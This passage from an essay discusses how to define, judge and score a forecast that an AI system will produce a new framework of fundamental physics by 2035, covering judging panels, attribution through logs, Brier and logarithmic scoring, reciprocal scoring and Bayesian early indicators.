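The **judges** could be one person or several. Kalshi, another prediction market, has a staff member with good judgement decide, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. That is quick and probably fine for most questions, but few physicists would accept one employee's verdict on a new theory of gravity. If five judges each had an 80% chance of being right, independently of one another, a simple majority would be right 94% of the time. If four votes were required, the panel would accept a false candidate less than 1% of the time but a genuine one only 74% of the time. Physicists share training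 and tastes, so their mistakes are not independent and a panel gains less than this.

The rule needs two dates, a deadline for publishing the theory and a later date for judging it. If both fell on 31 December 2035, a theory published that autumn would have almost no chance of qualifying, and forecasters would partly be predicting how quickly physicists assess new theories.

Finally, the judges may **still be undecided** on the decision date. Automatically resolving the question as no would turn it into a forecast of how quickly physicists reach agreement, much as the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait did for the Millennium problems. Cancelling the question would be worse. Judges are most likely to be undecided when there is a serious candidate, so cancelling would mainly remove near misses and slow successes, making forecasters who always said no look better than they should. Postponing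 the decision is reasonable if there is a limit. Each judge could also state a probability that the candidate qualifies, and forecasters could be scored against the median instead of a yes or no.

The rewritten prediction might look like this:

1. By 31 December 2035, someone will have made public a theory of fundamental physics that drops or redefines at least one listed basic concept and recovers the tested results of the theory it replaces.
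2. A complete log will show that an AI system stated the central new idea before any person working with it did.
3. By 31 December 2040, the theory will have given a measured number that earlier theories can't derive, with nothing adjusted to fit, or an experiment will have confirmed one of its new predictions at five sigma.
4. Five named judges, none of them paid by an AI company, will vote on that date, and a yes needs four votes.
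5. If neither side has four votes, the median of the judges' probabilities replaces the yes or no.

A good way to check a draft prediction is to apply it to old theories, leaving out the clause about AI. General relativity passes because it explained Mercury's orbit. Quantum mechanics passes because Hylleraas's calculation for helium came four years after Heisenberg's paper. Planck's formula of October 1900 fails because it fit the data without new concepts, and Nordström's theory fails because it got Mercury's orbit wrong. Special relativity probably fails too, because Lorentz's ether theory predicted the same measurements. Counting it would require loosening the third clause, which would also let in some theories that merely restate old results.

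### Who should decide?

A Nobel Prize comes too late to settle a prediction. According to Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize delay*, about 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with about 60% after 1985. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* gives recent average waits of 26 years in medicine, the shortest of the three science prizes, and 30 years in chemistry, the longest, so the average for physics must lie between them. At that rate, a theory published in 2035 would win its prize in the early 2060s.

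The wait also varies widely. AIP's *Nobels by the Numbers* (2018) lists one year for Chen Ning Yang and T. D. Lee, who questioned in 1956 whether the weak force treats left and right alike, and 49 years for Peter Higgs and François Englert. These figures leave out discoveries that have not yet won a Nobel Prize.

Using the prize to check a prediction can also give the wrong answer. Einstein's prize, for example, wasn't for relativity. An AI system can't win because only living people and organisations are eligible, and a prize for its human partners wouldn't show how much the system had contributed.

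Textbooks appear sooner. Hermann Weyl published one on general relativity in 1918, before anyone had measured the bending of starlight. But string theory has had textbooks since the 1980s without a decisive test, so a textbook shows that people teach a theory, whether or not it is right.

A confirmed new prediction is much better evidence, though not perfect. Sommerfeld's formula for the fine structure of hydrogen matched experiments even though his picture of the atom was wrong.

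| Decider | Delay after the theory appears | How it could wrongly give a yes | How it could wrongly give a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | Recently 26 to 30 years on average | The committee honours a great result that isn't a new framework | The committee honours the discoverer for something else, or the discoverer dies first |
| Panel named in advance | Set by the rule, for example five years | The judges favour a fashionable theory that later fails | The judges distrust an unfamiliar idea |
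| Textbook adoption | Three years for general relativity, but it varies | Authors teach an untested theory | Authors wait for confirmation |
| Confirmed new prediction | From 4 to 99 years in past cases | A wrong theory happens to give the right number | No suitable instrument exists |
| Rediscovery test | Months | Later knowledge leaks into the training data | The system had too little old text |

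A rediscovery test, such as the Einstein test, can only show that an AI system is able to produce a theory like general relativity. It is a useful early sign, but it can't settle whether a system has produced a new theory.

An outside body chosen to decide the outcome may also cease to exist. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the result of a long-running contest based on the Turing test. It closed in March 2025 as "Ambiguous", probably because the contest no longer existed. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general AI", includes an equivalent of the same test among its four criteria. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to expose the machine. When a question requires several criteria to be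 met, the hardest one largely determines the date.

A panel named in advance, with substitutes, is therefore the most practical choice for a 2035 forecast. Forecasters could add a companion question on whether an experiment will have confirmed a new prediction of the theory by 2060. If the panel said yes in 2040 and the prediction later failed, people would at least know the panel had been wrong.

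### How much of the discovery was the AI's?

Attribution may cause even more trouble than rank. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* offered separate answers for a human proof, an AI proof and a collaboration. At one point these stood at 3%, 3% and 8%. Separate answers are better than a single yes or no, but a proof counts as human only if it had no "significant" AI assistance, and people will disagree about what is significant. Alpöge's proof with Claude looks like a collaboration, but the rules require publication in a prestigious journal, and he released it only as computer code.

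The question of who discovered a theory is easier to answer as three questions: who chose the problem, who had the central idea, and who saw that the answer mattered. Few people would call general relativity Grossmann's theory, although he found the mathematics for it, because Einstein chose the problem and had the central idea. A forecast that AI will produce such a theory should therefore count as correct if an AI system does what Einstein did and a physicist finds the mathematics, but not if the roles are reversed.

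In his survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes an assistant that works under close human direction from an "AI Scientist" that forms hypotheses, designs and runs tests, and revises its theories. He thinks people are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. He also calls for complete provenance, a full record of how a system reached its results. For a theory, this would include the prompts, the system's replies, its files and any failed runs.

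Judges could search such a log for the first appearance of each key idea and see who wrote it. This would be far quicker than reading everything, since Chandrasekaran's work alone took about 400 million tokens. The physicist should have to deposit a digital fingerprint of the log regularly during the work, so that any later edits can be detected. A company that wants to protect trade secrets could show the full log only to the judges. If there is no log, the answer should be no, even if that sometimes denies an AI system credit it deserves.

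Logs leave out what the physicist thought or discussed with colleagues before typing a prompt. They also make it easy to overlook who selected an idea. If a system writes 1,000 candidate theories and a physicist notices that one is promising, the log will show that the AI stated the idea first, even though it was the physicist who saw that it mattered. The rule should therefore also cover whether the system picked out that theory itself.

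Judges could partly fill the first gap by running the system again. If it reaches the central idea in 30 of 100 runs from the original prompt, the physicist's later messages weren't essential. If it reaches the idea only after seeing the physicist's tenth message, that message probably contained the decisive hint. For this test, the company would have to preserve the version of the model that the physicist used, and the judges would have to run it without access to the published theory.

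### Scoring forecasters

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(f − x)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives the 2035 theory a 10% chance and Ben gives it 40%. If no theory appears, Ana scores 0.01 and Ben 0.16. If one does, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben 0.36. Now suppose the true chance is 20%. On average Ana would score 0.17 and Ben 0.20, while someone who said 20% would score 0.16. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating what they believe, but the advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single outcome. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses. Fundamental physics won't produce 100 new frameworks, so forecasters have to build a record on other questions.

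The Brier score also adds only a small penalty for dismissing a rare event. If the theory appears, someone who gave it 1% scores 0.98, not much worse than Ana's 0.81. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for rare catastrophes, and the same reasoning applies here. When the event happens, the logarithmic score for a forecast f is −ln f, which is 4.6 for the 1% forecast and 2.3 for Ana's 10%.

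Readers can immediately check whether a forecaster's predictions for different periods are consistent. If the chance of an event is 10% in five years and the rate stays constant, it is 1 − 0.9² = 19% in ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people usually raised their forecasts too little as the period got longer. A smaller rise can be reasonable, though, for example if the forecaster thinks AI will either find a new theory soon or prove unable to find one at all.

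Reciprocal scoring is a more ambitious way to assess forecasts before the outcome is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best strategy is to aim for accuracy too.

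They first tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. They asked 1,284 people to forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third by chance. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

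In a second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams weren't in contact, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They still badly underestimated the number of deaths. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when nearly 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September.

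Agreement between forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Karger and colleagues admit that their method is "not knave-proof", since forecasters might coordinate with a friend on the other team or all settle on a number that anyone could find with a quick search. After the second study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference was usually small.

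A more serious problem for forecasts about AI and physics is that reciprocal scoring penalises someone who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong. In the December 2024 survey, anyone who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026 would have got a very poor score, because the median answer was about 2054. The method is probably best for making a group think carefully, and much less useful for finding the few people who foresee a sudden change.

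Debate may not bring people's views closer either. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

### Can anyone forecast decades ahead?

Tetlock and colleagues have some of the best evidence on this. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which borders would change. By 2022 they could score all the answers.

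| Subject | Average Brier score, specialists | Average Brier score, others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists showed foresight about nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders. Both groups did worse over longer periods, and their accuracy on borders fell two and a half times as fast. The study was small, with 15 specialists on nuclear weapons, and people answered quickly on a rough scale. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

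A new framework for physics is more like nuclear war, another question in the 1997 study, than like these subjects. Nuclear specialists thought war less likely than the others did, and since none happened, they got better scores (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Similarly, physicists who dismiss the idea that AI could produce such a framework will look like excellent forecasters every year until it does, if it ever does.

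### Early indicators

Forecasters can learn more before 2035 by agreeing on indicators, which are earlier events that are more likely if the theory is coming than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance and chooses as an indicator that an AI system passes a leak-free rediscovery test for general relativity by the end of 2029. They think this has a 60% chance of happening if the theory is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. If a system passes, Bayes' rule gives

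0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

If no system passes, the same calculation with 40% and 80% gives 0.08 / 0.72, or about 11%. The indicator is useful because either result would change the forecast considerably.

The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the 60% and the 20% is not. Nobody can count past cases, because no AI system has yet produced such a theory. The second number matters most, and small changes to it have a large effect:

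| Chance of the indicator if no theory is coming | Forecast after the indicator appears |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 20% |

The chance of a pass if no theory is coming is also hard to estimate, because the theory could be missing for very different reasons. AI might lack the ability, in which case a pass would be unlikely, perhaps 5%. Or AI might have the ability while physics lacks the necessary data, in which case a pass would be as likely as if the theory were coming. If these two explanations are equally probable, the chance should be about 33% instead of 20%, and a pass would raise the forecast only to about 32%.

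Developers can also make an indicator less informative by building systems to pass it, because a pass then becomes more likely whether or not AI will soon produce a new theory.

The IMO shows how differently people can interpret an indicator. In February 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also wrote in advance that a win might raise his probability of "transformational AI" by 2040 from 25% to 40%. This doubles the odds, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't.

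Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal revealed little about progress because the contest happened to have almost no problems of the right difficulty to show an improvement. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano couldn't have known this in 2022, but he could have made his prediction about a level of difficulty instead of a medal. He did so to some extent in a separate forecast, which gave AI a chance below 4% of solving the hardest problem, and the models failed to solve it.

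Epoch AI had also published its interpretation of the possible results before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*. This is good practice because people can easily decide afterwards that a surprising result was decisive or meaningless. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring to judge how informative a question is. For the rediscovery test, forecasters could each write down the two probabilities and then predict what a second group had written. A wide spread in their answers would show that a pass would do little to resolve their disagreement.

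Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a system rediscovers general relativity and then special relativity, the second success may follow almost automatically from the first. Tripling the odds for each success would raise a forecast from 20% to 69%, but the right answer might be close to 43%, the result of tripling them once.
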